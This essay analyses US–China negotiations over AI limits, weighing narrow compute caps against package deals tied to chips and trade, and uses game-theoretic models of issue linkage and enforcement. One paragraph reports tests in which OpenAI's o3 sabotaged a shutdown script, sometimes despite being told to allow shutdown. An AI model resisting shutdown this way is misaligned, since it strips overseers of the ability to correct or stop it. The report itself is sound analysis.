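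China has since kept to this position. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks with the United States an "important pathway" while repeating that the UN should have the central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. China could probably accept the first two commitments in Chips for Peace in some form. The third, which cuts non-members off from chips, is close to what China has opposed since 2023.

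These documents don't offer a compute cap in exchange for access. Someone would still have to negotiate that trade, and it is uncertain how much China would give for American chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that, around the May 2026 summit, the United States approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The paper says China was unlikely to accept such "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. It also calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks.

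In September US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China had not taken up Trump's offer of advanced chips, so there was no need to relax controls further, according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026). Chinese companies may be keener to buy the chips than their government is to let them. Several suggested changes to the American sales conditions, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), and smuggling also suggests strong demand. The Chinese government has to weigh that demand against its wish to build a domestic chip industry. Relief from controls on chipmaking equipment might serve that wish better than finished chips would, but the United States would find it much harder to grant.

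### Which subjects to leave out

The hardest item in a package can block the rest, so a cap that had to wait until Taiwan's status was settled might never come into force. The Korea Times column opposes any package deal for this reason, arguing that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Singer calls a grand bargain that ends US–China competition in AI "neither realistic nor desirable".

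Supporters can reply that a wider bargain need not cover everything. Tariffs and chip sales are relatively easy to bargain over because governments can adjust them by degrees, deliver them in stages and withdraw them after a breach. Sovereignty over Taiwan cannot be adjusted, staged or withdrawn in this way, and the United States has no right to cede it. Both MacCarthy's proposal and The Cairo Review's leave it out. Dugan mentions only "Taiwan exports", which could mean chip supplies rather than the island's status.

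The two governments have made a smaller trade of this kind. In 2025 China guaranteed supplies of rare earths, metals used in products such as missiles and drones, in return for lower American tariffs, according to NDTV. They extended this trade truce by two months in September 2026. The deal shows that they can exchange concessions on different goods without first settling their dispute over Taiwan. It's weaker evidence that they could do the same for AI, because neither side had to stop developing a technology it considers vital.

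Governments can still raise a subject in negotiations even if the agreement is meant to leave it out. Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that when he went to Beijing to discuss AI risks, he first heard complaints about export controls. He would tighten the controls anyway and cooperate only on dangers that threaten both countries. Supporters of a wider bargain could take the same experience as a sign that China has already made clear it wants looser export controls in return for a deal.

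The United States may be unable to deliver the chips that a wider bargain would promise China. In November 2026, hours before Trump left for Asia, his administration restricted China's remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). After Nvidia's chief executive resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicted that Congress would add more export controls to the annual defence bill. China would have reason to doubt a president's promise of chips if Congress could block them the following year.

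The United States may also be giving away some of its leverage, because China has little reason to accept limits on AI in exchange for chips it can already buy. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times, although approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder".

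## The case against binding limits of either kind for now

Some American analysts think the United States should sign neither a narrow nor a comprehensive agreement for now. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), expects an agreement to become possible once the American lead in AI has grown. Others reject enforceable limits altogether, because they think a treaty would hold back only the countries that obeyed it or because they are sure China would not obey.

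### Pressure before agreement

McGuire, the former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accepts that AI-assisted terrorism threatens both the United States and China and will eventually require them to cooperate. But he doubts that preventing it is China's priority. In May 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and said Beijing believed it could close the gap. That belief would give China a strong reason to refuse limits.

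His evidence about Beijing's motives comes mostly from its past conduct. Chinese diplomats used the 2024 talks to complain about chip controls, and China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in 2024, likewise said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side had sought geopolitical advantage in the talks. But he also said that Chinese researchers now take the risks more seriously and that Chinese leaders discuss them more openly. He thought several capable models had given China confidence. If that confidence makes Beijing more willing to talk, weakening it might not help.

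McGuire sees three ways to change China's position. The United States could loosen its chip controls and hope China behaves well, or wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing. He prefers the third, "maximum pressure", which would close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips, or make their own with American tools. He says tighter controls could widen the gap between the two countries in AI to eighteen or twenty-four months. Meanwhile, the two governments could hold talks limited to safety, excluding export controls.

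The earlier condition for signing helps show why a wider gap might matter. China's loss from a limit, *C*, includes the chance of overtaking the United States. Suppose China values overtaking at 20 units and gives itself a 40% chance, so that it loses 8 units by signing. If tighter controls cut that chance to 10%, it loses only 2, and a government that expected the limit to prevent 3 units of damage would now accept it. McGuire adds that China would see American AI as a grave threat and would welcome even modest constraints on it. He expects China to comply because superior American models would help the United States detect and punish cheating.

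The last step of McGuire's argument is mostly assertion. He says any agreement made today would be impossible to verify, but he doesn't explain how better models would find a hidden training run. He also says China would have little leverage in the negotiations, so the United States would have to accept limits that China could do little to force on it.

### The evidence for a larger lead

McGuire gives no calculation for the eighteen or twenty-four months. His best evidence that controls have an effect is in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis comparing the production plans of Nvidia and the Chinese company Huawei. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the companies' own plans would widen the gap to seventeen times by late 2027. He estimated that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates, and four million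 in 2027, the computing power it produced each year would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

These figures show how much Chinese companies need American chips, but they don't measure the lead in months. A rough conversion is possible because, according to McGuire, the compute used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months. If China has a sixteenth of America's compute, as 80,000 Hours estimates, it is four doublings, or two years, behind. If it has a fifth, it is about fourteen months behind. Yet its models trail by only about six and a half months by 80,000 Hours' count, partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones. A lead of eighteen months or more is therefore conceivable, but the United States would probably have to stop Chinese companies from copying American models as well as from getting American chips.

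McGuire returned to the question in September 2026 in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He now put the lead at six months to a year, and he also argued that no trailing state has accepted limits on a strategically critical technology before concluding that it had lost the race. His main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev signed it after deciding that his country could not afford the competition. The pattern fits McGuire's theory but comes from a small number of treaties between the same two countries.

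### Narrow talks and outside leverage

McGuire proposes narrow talks as part of a broader strategy. He would keep chips out of the discussion while using chip controls to change what China was willing to accept in it. This counts as linkage under Stein's definition, though not under Poast's narrower one.

McGuire also doesn't offer to relax the controls if China signs. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build. Goldstein and Salib would use pressure more openly, as a threat to secure a mutual deal. China could avoid that threat by agreeing to limits, whereas McGuire's pressure works only if China concludes that it cannot win.

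MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, answer McGuire directly. They agree that export controls should stay out of safety talks, but they say the talks should not share the controls' goal of limiting what Chinese models can do. They want the governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without negotiating, and then each to act on its own judgement. They compare this with the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, in which the governments negotiated the announcement of a policy each already supported. Their approach separates safety talks from export controls more fully than McGuire's does, but it could hardly produce a compute cap, which a government would accept only if its rival did too.

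### Dialogue without enforceable limits

*AI Dialogue with China* (2026), from the American think tank R Street Institute, also supports talks. It favours voluntary norms and crisis channels like the Cold War hotline, but warns that productive talks can drift into binding commitments. It is especially concerned that finance officials might want something to announce at a summit.

R Street describes two ways a treaty can hurt the countries that honour it. A rival can leave openly and build without restriction, as Japan did with the interwar naval treaties, or it can stay in and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The Soviet case is strong evidence that governments will break a promise nobody can check, but weaker evidence against an AI treaty with inspections, because the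 convention had none.

R Street replies that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities. But the limits in the MIRI draft are based on training compute and chips, not parameters. R Street also says that a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it. R Street offers no evidence for this claim, which is more plausible for a ban on certain research than for a cap on large training runs.

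It also fears that rivals would catch up if the United States restrained its own companies. A scholar writing in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) replies, much as ChinaTalk did, that an American slowdown would slow China too. Both could be right if Chinese companies closed the existing gap before slowing down.

American policy in 2026 came closest to R Street's position. In September, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but these restrain neither country and have no means of verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Trump has since declared that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

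### The expectation of cheating

Dodge and Hochberg wrote *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* in July 2026 for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. First, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies could ignore it. Second, China is behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

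Dodge and Hochberg think China would eagerly sign serious limits and then cheat, which contradicts part of McGuire's account. He thinks China is deeply sceptical of arms control and would refuse such limits. Perhaps China likes broad declarations about governance and dislikes limits that others could enforce. If so, its support for the declarations is weak evidence of what it would do under a treaty with inspections.

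Dodge and Hochberg support their prediction by analogy to Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles without serious punishment, and to the Soviet Union and later Russia, which had a poor record of compliance. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets and broke into roughly four. The campaign shows that China will use AI aggressively against its rivals, but it is not an example of China breaking a treaty, because no treaty prohibited it.

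They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise without waiting for China's agreement. They put the "half-life" of these chokepoints at five to ten years. That estimate comes from a section that they say an AI model largely wrote and they edited. They admit that enforcement is leaky, and cite fraud charges in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They take such leaks as evidence that a treaty could not be enforced, but the leaks also weaken their own plan. They could reply that the United States needs less cooperation from China to control exports than to inspect Chinese data centres.

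Their article also contains evidence for the other side. They describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that, in layman's terms, AI is developing "a mind of its own", yet they recommend going "as quickly as possible". That advice makes sense if falling behind China is more dangerous than losing control of an American system, but they never compare the two risks.

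### What pressure might do to China

Export controls may encourage China to build the chip industry they are meant to hold back. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) argued that blocking Nvidia's sales would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. McGuire answers that Huawei is falling further behind. The two claims are compatible for now, since China could be trying harder and still falling behind.

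*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes a middle position, concluding that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. This is a problem for McGuire, because a government that expects to catch up late may prefer to wait rather than sign. Closing the loopholes would also have drawbacks. According to a Brookings essay, extending chip controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies.

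It is also unclear how much China minds losing American chips. McGuire called its refusal to import some of them "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) attributes China's hesitation over H200 chips partly to a fear of new security vulnerabilities. If that fear is real, Beijing may accept slower progress to avoid depending on American chips.

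Pressure could also confirm the suspicion, already common in Chinese state media, that talk of safety is a way of containing China. The *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). McGuire's plan, like Amodei's, combines an appeal to safety with chip controls. The editorial suggests how Chinese officials would present McGuire's plan at home, though it doesn't prove that Beijing would refuse to negotiate.

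Some Chinese leaders appear to fear AI itself. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported a warning from China's spy chief that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the newspaper that the warning reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, a plan that starts by holding China back could lose support from the officials most worried about AI. The Cairo Review also warns that American pressure could lead to conflict.

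### The time it takes to build a lead

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, of the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks people keep finding new Chinese advantages to fear, such as electricity supply, even though China lacks the chips to turn that electricity into a lead. "Get ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against limits. McGuire does specify a lead in months, but he would negotiate when China concluded that it could not catch up, which nobody can observe directly.

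By his own figures, the wait could be long. Even if Chinese AI stood still, the American lead could grow by only one month per month, so going from eight months to eighteen would take at least ten months. If China advanced at half the American speed, it would take twenty months to reach an eighteen-month lead and thirty-two to reach a twenty-four-month lead. McGuire says AI models are doubling in capability every four months, so in twenty months they would double five times with no international limit in force.

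McGuire could reply that waiting loses nothing, because China would not accept a meaningful limit today. That may be true, but as far as public sources show, the United States has not offered China such a limit to find out. A larger lead might also let the United States slow its own companies without falling behind, which is why Amodei wants one. But in September Trump repeatedly rejected calls for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a larger lead would not by itself lead to a slowdown.

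## Does adding issues make an agreement easier to reach and to enforce?

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have modeled whether adding issues helps or hinders an agreement, and a few have tested the models' predictions on past negotiations. In the models, adding issues can help or hinder, depending on what each government would gain and lose on each issue.

### Trading one subject against another

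Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known attempts to link issues came from governments trying to use their power on one issue to make gains on others. They used the economic theory of exchange to argue that linkage can also benefit both sides, because two governments that care about different things can trade concessions just as two people can trade goods.

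Suppose country A wants a compute cap, and country B wants relief from A's chip controls. The values here are invented.

| Subject | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | +4 | −1 |
| Chip relief | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

B would refuse the cap by itself, and A would refuse chip relief by itself, but each gains 2 from the package. Chip relief compensates B for accepting the cap, as money would in a private sale.

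The trade depends on the two governments valuing the subjects differently. If B valued chip relief at less than 1, it would still lose from the package and would refuse it. Adding up the values also assumes that neither subject affects the value of the other. If the extra chips made the cap harder to police, reducing A's gain from the cap from 4 to 1, A would lose 1 from the package.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of subjects as something negotiators can change by adding or removing items. Adding a subject can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but it can also shrink or eliminate that zone. For example, B might add a demand over Taiwan worth +10 to B and −12 to A. The package would then be worth 12 to B and −10 to A, so A would refuse all of it, including the cap and the chip relief that both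 governments would have signed without the demand.

Dropping the third subject would solve the problem, but B may not agree to that. Its leaders may have promised people at home progress on Taiwan, or they may hope that A will give in. To keep the demand in the package, B would have to offer another concession worth more than 10 to A but less than 12 to B. The chip relief was a better addition because B gained more from it than A lost, whereas A would lose more from the Taiwan demand than B would gain.

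Adding a subject can also help one side at the other's expense. If the United States threatened China with new tariffs unless it accepted a cap, China might sign to avoid the tariffs and still end up worse off than it would have been without the threat. Vaaßen describes a milder case from a 2007 model by the economist Nuno Limão, in which a large economy ties lower tariffs to a smaller partner's cooperation on a non-trade subject. The large economy gains, but the smaller one may not, even though it pays lower tariffs.

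Long agendas also take more work to negotiate. Vaaßen reports an argument by Horn and Mavroidis, who imagine a trade agreement and an environmental agreement that each involve four combinations of strategies. Negotiators who pool the two have sixteen to consider. By the same arithmetic, a package of AI, chips, tariffs and Taiwan would have 256. Real negotiators don't work through every combination, but specialists in one subject have to learn about the others, and gaps in their knowledge can make talks fail.

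Offering to link issues can make a government look weak. Morrow (1992), in *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining*, studied governments that don't know how far their opponent is willing to go. A government that is ready to fight has little need to offer a concession on a second issue, so an opponent may take such an offer as a sign of weakness and hold out for more. A government that foresees this may never make the offer, even if the trade is a good one. In AI talks, an American proposal to ease chip restrictions could persuade China that Washington was desperate for a cap. The problem should be smaller in ordinary negotiations than in a crisis, and smaller still if both issues are on the agenda from the start, because then neither side has to raise the second.

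### Borrowing punishment from another subject

No court can make the United States or China obey a treaty, so an agreement between them lasts only if each prefers keeping it to breaking it. Economists usually study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each country chooses in every period to cooperate or cheat. A country does better in the short run by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In the simplest version, a country that discovers cheating stops cooperating forever.

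Let *d* be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. If cooperation is worth *v* per period, a cheater loses *dv* in the next period, *d*²*v* in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*) times *v*, so the agreement holds if

one-time gain from cheating ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *v*.

With *d* = 0.8, the multiplier is 4. Suppose a country would gain 10 by cheating on a compute cap and 2 per period by cooperating on it, while under a trade agreement it would gain less by cheating and more by cooperating.

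| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Value per period | Future loss | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Trade alone | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Cap and trade pooled | 14 | 5 | 20 | Yes |

In the pooled agreement, a country that cheats on either subject loses cooperation on both, so it might as well cheat on both at once. Its gain from cheating therefore rises to 14, but its future loss rises to 20, so the cap now holds. Under separate agreements, the future loss exceeded the gain by 8 for trade and fell short of it by 2 for the cap. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls the surplus "slack enforcing power", and linkage lets governments apply it to another subject.

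The idea comes from research on price-fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked whether companies that compete in several markets find it easier to collude. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates their answer with two markets. In the first, two companies discount the future by *d* per period and can keep prices high if *d* is at least 0.5. In the second, they discount it more steeply, by *d*² per period, so *d* must be at least about 0.707. If they punish cheating in either market by retaliating in both, they can collude in both when *d* + *d*² ≥ 1, which requires a *d* of at least about 0.618. Companies with a *d* of 0.65 could therefore fix prices in the second market only by linking it to the first.

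Pooling adds nothing if the companies and markets are identical and independent, which Bernheim and Whinston call an "irrelevance result". In the AI example, two agreements that each offer a gain of 10 and a value of 2 fail both separately (8 against 10) and together (16 against 20), because neither has any slack to make up the other's shortfall.

An exception arises if losses hurt more when they happen together. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, considers companies whose payoff in one market depends on their results in others. Neubauer (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Collusion and the Internal Structure of Firms*, explains that such companies may fear two simultaneous punishments more than the sum of two separate ones, which makes collusion easier. Similarly, a government might cope with losing either foreign chips or an export market, but face a domestic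 crisis if it lost both in the same year.

Spagnolo applied this reasoning to treaties in a model of two countries and any number of issues. He found that a single "grand international agreement" is usually best, and that rules that stop countries from punishing a breach on one issue with measures on another only make them worse off. This is the most favourable theoretical result for a comprehensive agreement, but it depends on leaving out the burdens of complexity and bureaucracy, which are many people's main reason for wanting a narrow agreement.

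Spagnolo makes an exception for pairs of subjects where a country gains more from cheating on one if it also cheats on the other. Chips and a compute cap probably fit this description, since smuggled chips are more useful to a government that plans to break the cap. Such a government would be easier to trust if it had handed the two subjects to independent agencies that would not coordinate their cheating. Linking the subjects can then do harm if it prevents this delegation and the two have similar slack, so that moving slack from one to the other achieves little. However, neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to give an agency that much independence over frontier AI.

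Pooled punishment also requires someone with the authority to order it. Neubauer points out that the models assume one decision-maker controls what a company does in every market. If each division has its own manager who cares only about that division's profits, the threat to retaliate everywhere is not credible. Governments have the same problem. A trade ministry that had spent years opening a market would resist closing it to punish an unlicensed training run, and the other side would know that.

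Using the punishment from a trade agreement to enforce the AI cap may also weaken trade cooperation. According to Vaaßen, Limão showed in 2005 that linking issues that governments value independently only shifts enforcement between them, whereas linking suitably interdependent issues can increase total enforcement. Suppose the trade agreement were so ambitious that a government gained 12 by cheating on it. The trade agreement would just hold on its own, but the combined agreement would fail because cheating on both parts would gain a government 22 and lose it only 20. The governments could save the cap only by accepting a less ambitious trade agreement, and exporters might object to giving up trade benefits for AI safety.

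Maggi's survey *Issue Linkage* (2016) combines negotiation, enforcement and participation linkage in one model. According to Vaaßen's summary, none of the three helps unless the issues are interdependent or differ in what they offer the parties. Interdependence can make enforcement linkage worthwhile, and differences can make any of the three worthwhile, although some countries may still lose. Maggi was puzzled that governments link issues far less often than most of the theory implies they should. He thought the main reason was the cost of negotiating, but that this needed empirical testing.

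Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) argue in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation* that governments have a reason to bring two issues under common rules when cooperation on one harms the other. When cooperation on one helps the other, governments can benefit without combining them. For example, if easing export controls on chips made a cap on AI development harder to enforce, governments would have a reason to negotiate the two together. But a register of large chip clusters, set up to enforce the cap, might also help catch chip smugglers, and governments could gain from that without merging the cap with their export controls.

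### What pooling can cost

Now suppose the cap is worth 3 per period instead of 2. A government that broke it would gain 10 but lose 12 in future cooperation, so the cap holds by itself, as does the trade agreement. The governments pool the two anyway, perhaps because China would not have signed the cap without better access to the American market. Later a quarrel cuts the value of trade cooperation from 3 to 0.2. The pooled agreement is now worth 3.2 per period, so a government that breaks it gains 14 and loses only 12.8 in future cooperation. Both the cap and the trade agreement collapse. If the governments had kept them separate, the trade agreement would still have collapsed, because a government that broke it would gain 4 and lose only 0.8, but the cap would have survived.

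This assumes the parties treat the package as all or nothing. They could in principle agree to drop the trade agreement and keep the cap, since both gain from the cap alone. But the quarrel would be a bad time to renegotiate, and each side might suspect the other of wanting to keep only the parts it liked.

*Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) models countries that may want to keep one part of an agreement and leave another. It gives the example of Brexit, where Britain would arguably have liked to keep free trade in goods with the European Union while ending the free movement of workers. In the model, two countries sign agreements on two subjects without knowing how well either will turn out. Each country later learns privately whether cooperation on each subject is good or bad for it. Neither can verify the other's complaints, so neither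 will pay the other to stay. If the two agreements are linked, a country that leaves one must leave both.

For example, suppose cooperation on each of two subjects has an even chance of turning out well for each country, and a good result is worth 10. A separate agreement survives only if it turns out well for both countries, which happens a quarter of the time, so two separate agreements are worth 5 to each country on average. In a package, a country can accept a bad result on one subject in exchange for a good result on the other, and it leaves only if both turn out badly. If a bad result is worth −2, the package is worth 6.75 on average and is the better choice. If a bad result is worth −8, the package is worth only 4.5, because countries often stay in it despite a large loss on one subject.

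For someone who cares mainly about the cap, the relevant measure is how often it survives. In both versions of this example, it survives 25% of the time as a separate agreement and about 56% of the time in the package. The package can therefore make the cap more likely to survive even if the governments would have been better off, on average, with separate agreements.

This protection disappears if the other subject matters more and is less reliable. Suppose trade matters so much that a country stays in the package if trade turns out well and leaves if it doesn't, whatever happens on AI. If trade has a 50% chance of turning out well for each of two countries and the cap has a 90% chance, a separate cap would survive 81% of the time and a package only 25%. Long and colleagues also find that pooling works best when the subjects have similar chances of success. A cap that both governments expected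 to keep valuing would therefore be a poor match for a trade truce they had to keep renewing.

These examples also assume that trouble on one subject doesn't make trouble on the other more or less likely. Long and colleagues observe that pooling works like insurance if one subject tends to go well when the other goes badly, but becomes less attractive if both tend to go badly together. The second pattern seems more likely between the United States and China, since a crisis over Taiwan would probably reduce the value of cooperation on trade, chips and AI at the same time. Stähler and Vaaßen add that shocks that hit both countries at once make separate agreements relatively more attractive.

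Mistaken accusations are another danger. Thomas imagines companies that cannot tell whether their sales fell because a rival cut its prices or because customers stayed away. If each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a false alarm, in which weak demand is mistaken for a price cut, and the companies end their cooperation when one occurs, the results depend on whether they have linked the markets.

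| Arrangement | Cooperation survives in both | In one | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Linked | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

In either market, the chance that cooperation survives falls from three-quarters to nine-sixteenths. Inspectors looking for hidden training runs would also raise false alarms, for instance over a data centre with an unexplained rise in power use. A government that had linked the cap to trade might then start a trade war over a training run that never happened. It could wait for better evidence, but that would give a real cheater more time.

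Thomas also found that when companies can see each other's actions in one market but not in another, the threat of punishment in the first may not help deter cheating in the second. Companies that face false alarms do best to save their harshest response for when both markets look bad. The transparent market looks bad only when someone has cheated there, so a company that cheats only in the other market can escape that response. Because tariffs are public and training runs can be secret, the threat of trade retaliation may do less to enforce a compute cap than the simple calculation suggests.

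### Bringing in other states

Participation linkage can help with free-riding, in which a state outside an AI agreement enjoys some of the safety it brings without accepting any limits. The economist William Nordhaus studied the same problem for climate change in 2015. According to Vaaßen, no coalition making efficient emissions cuts was stable without trade sanctions in Nordhaus's calibrated model, but small tariffs on non-members could hold a large one together. This result is encouraging for the MIRI draft's plan to sanction holdouts, because a cap would need much wider membership than a US–China deal if dangerous training became cheap.

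Nordhaus did not fully model how countries choose their sanctions, so he could not show how linking climate and trade would affect trade itself. Long and colleagues cite a warning by Carraro and Marchiori that linking two issues might increase membership in the agreement with a free-rider problem but reduce it in the other. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. A state that needed Chinese or American goods might join an AI agreement to keep buying them, but it might also look for other suppliers.

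### Evidence from past negotiations

Statistical evidence on linkage is scarce. Researchers rarely have large samples, and they can struggle to tell which negotiations involved linkage. They also tend to have better records of treaties that governments signed than of talks that failed.

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, addressed the last problem for European military alliances. He collected data on failed alliance negotiations and combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties, covering 1860 to 1945. He then used matching to compare negotiations in which a government had offered trade concessions with similar ones in which none had. The offers substantially increased the chance of an alliance.

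Matching can only correct for differences the researcher has measured. Governments may have offered trade concessions mostly when they sensed that a deal was close, which would make the offers look more effective than they were. Alliance partners also usually share an enemy. China and the United States would be negotiating about each other's power, so a trade concession might do less to secure an agreement.

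Poast's 2013 article, *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, examines what happened after governments signed alliance treaties. He chose alliances with buffer states, which lie between two rivals, as a hard test because their allies are strongly tempted to abandon or exploit them. Buffer states whose alliance treaties included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations than those whose treaties did not, and they avoided invasion and occupation more often. This fits the theory that adding a second issue gives partners more to lose. But a government might also include trade provisions because it already values the partner and would have been a more loyal ally anyway.

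Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied trade talks, whose subjects are closer to chips and tariffs. Farm groups in rich countries have often blocked imports that would benefit consumers and exporters. Davis argues that negotiators can overcome this opposition by tying farm trade to industrial trade, because manufacturers who want access to foreign markets then have a reason to lobby for concessions on farming. In a statistical analysis of American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999, she found that farm trade was liberalised more when an institution tied the subjects together, as in a round of world trade talks in which members had to settle them jointly. Without such an institution, a government that disliked the farm part could more easily hope to get the industrial part alone.

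Her findings weaken the earlier calculation, in which every added subject reduces the chance of a deal, because an added subject can also bring in supporters. In the United States, Nvidia and other chip companies might lobby for a package that included a compute cap if it reopened the Chinese market to them, whereas a cap alone would only reduce their sales. However, there is no institution comparable to the world trade system to make such a package credible. Washington and Beijing would have to link the issues themselves, and legislators or later leaders could undo the link.

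None of these studies concerns limits on a technology that both sides consider vital to their security. They give reason to expect that well-chosen trades can help governments agree. They are weaker evidence that trade will hold an AI agreement together, especially because an alliance makes its members stronger, while a cap requires them to give up strength.

### If one breach could decide the contest

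Repeated games assume that the players will meet again on much the same terms. Spagnolo notes that the games don't have to last forever, because the weight on the future can include a constant chance of ending. That adjustment could be large for AI. In the earlier example, if both governments thought there was a 10% chance each period that AI would change the world so much that today's agreements no longer mattered, *d* would fall from 0.8 to 0.72 and the multiplier from 4 to about 2.6. The pooled agreement, which held at 20 against 14, would fail at about 12.9 against 14.

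A greater problem is that cheating itself might end the game. Let *w* be the chance that a secret training run gives the cheater such a lasting advantage that nobody can punish it afterwards, and let *L* be what that advantage is worth. The pooled agreement then holds only if

14 + *w* × *L* ≤ (1 − *w*) × 20.

The agreement would fail once *w* exceeded 30% even if *L* were zero, and once *w* exceeded 10% if *L* were 40. As *w* approaches 100%, the right-hand side approaches zero and adding issues to the package makes no difference, because a government that expects to win outright will not worry about losing its export markets next year.

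How far this objection applies depends on where the cap is and what a training run just above it could produce. A run slightly over the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably produce nothing more capable than existing models, so *w* would be small and the threat of later punishment could still deter it. Better algorithms would raise *w* over time. A cap set just below the level at which AI could take over most AI research would be far more fragile, because a single breach might let the cheater get far ahead before anyone responded.

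Governments can reduce *w* by catching violations early. Linkage may help with this, because a state might accept intrusive inspections in return for chips or lower tariffs. It helps less with responding quickly, because a hidden cluster could pass the MIRI limit within weeks, while tariffs and most sanctions take months to do serious damage. Cutting off cloud services or seizing chips would work faster.

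Linking AI limits to other issues, such as trade, is most useful against breaches that are serious but not decisive. If one state exceeds a cap and the other punishes it by doing the same, they restart the race that both had agreed was dangerous. Trade measures allow a government to punish the cheater while keeping its own training runs below the limit. The threat of trade measures may also be more believable, because losing trade would cost the punishing government money, while resuming the race might do it far more harm.

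## Can limits on AI be separated from chips, trade and military power?

A compute cap limits training runs, but to enforce it, governments have to know who owns AI chips, where the chips are and what they are used for. In Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose how to collect this information. Nearly every step raises a dispute that supporters of a narrow agreement want to avoid.

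### From training runs to chip factories

Article V covers existing chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility, and register the type, number and location of its chips. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

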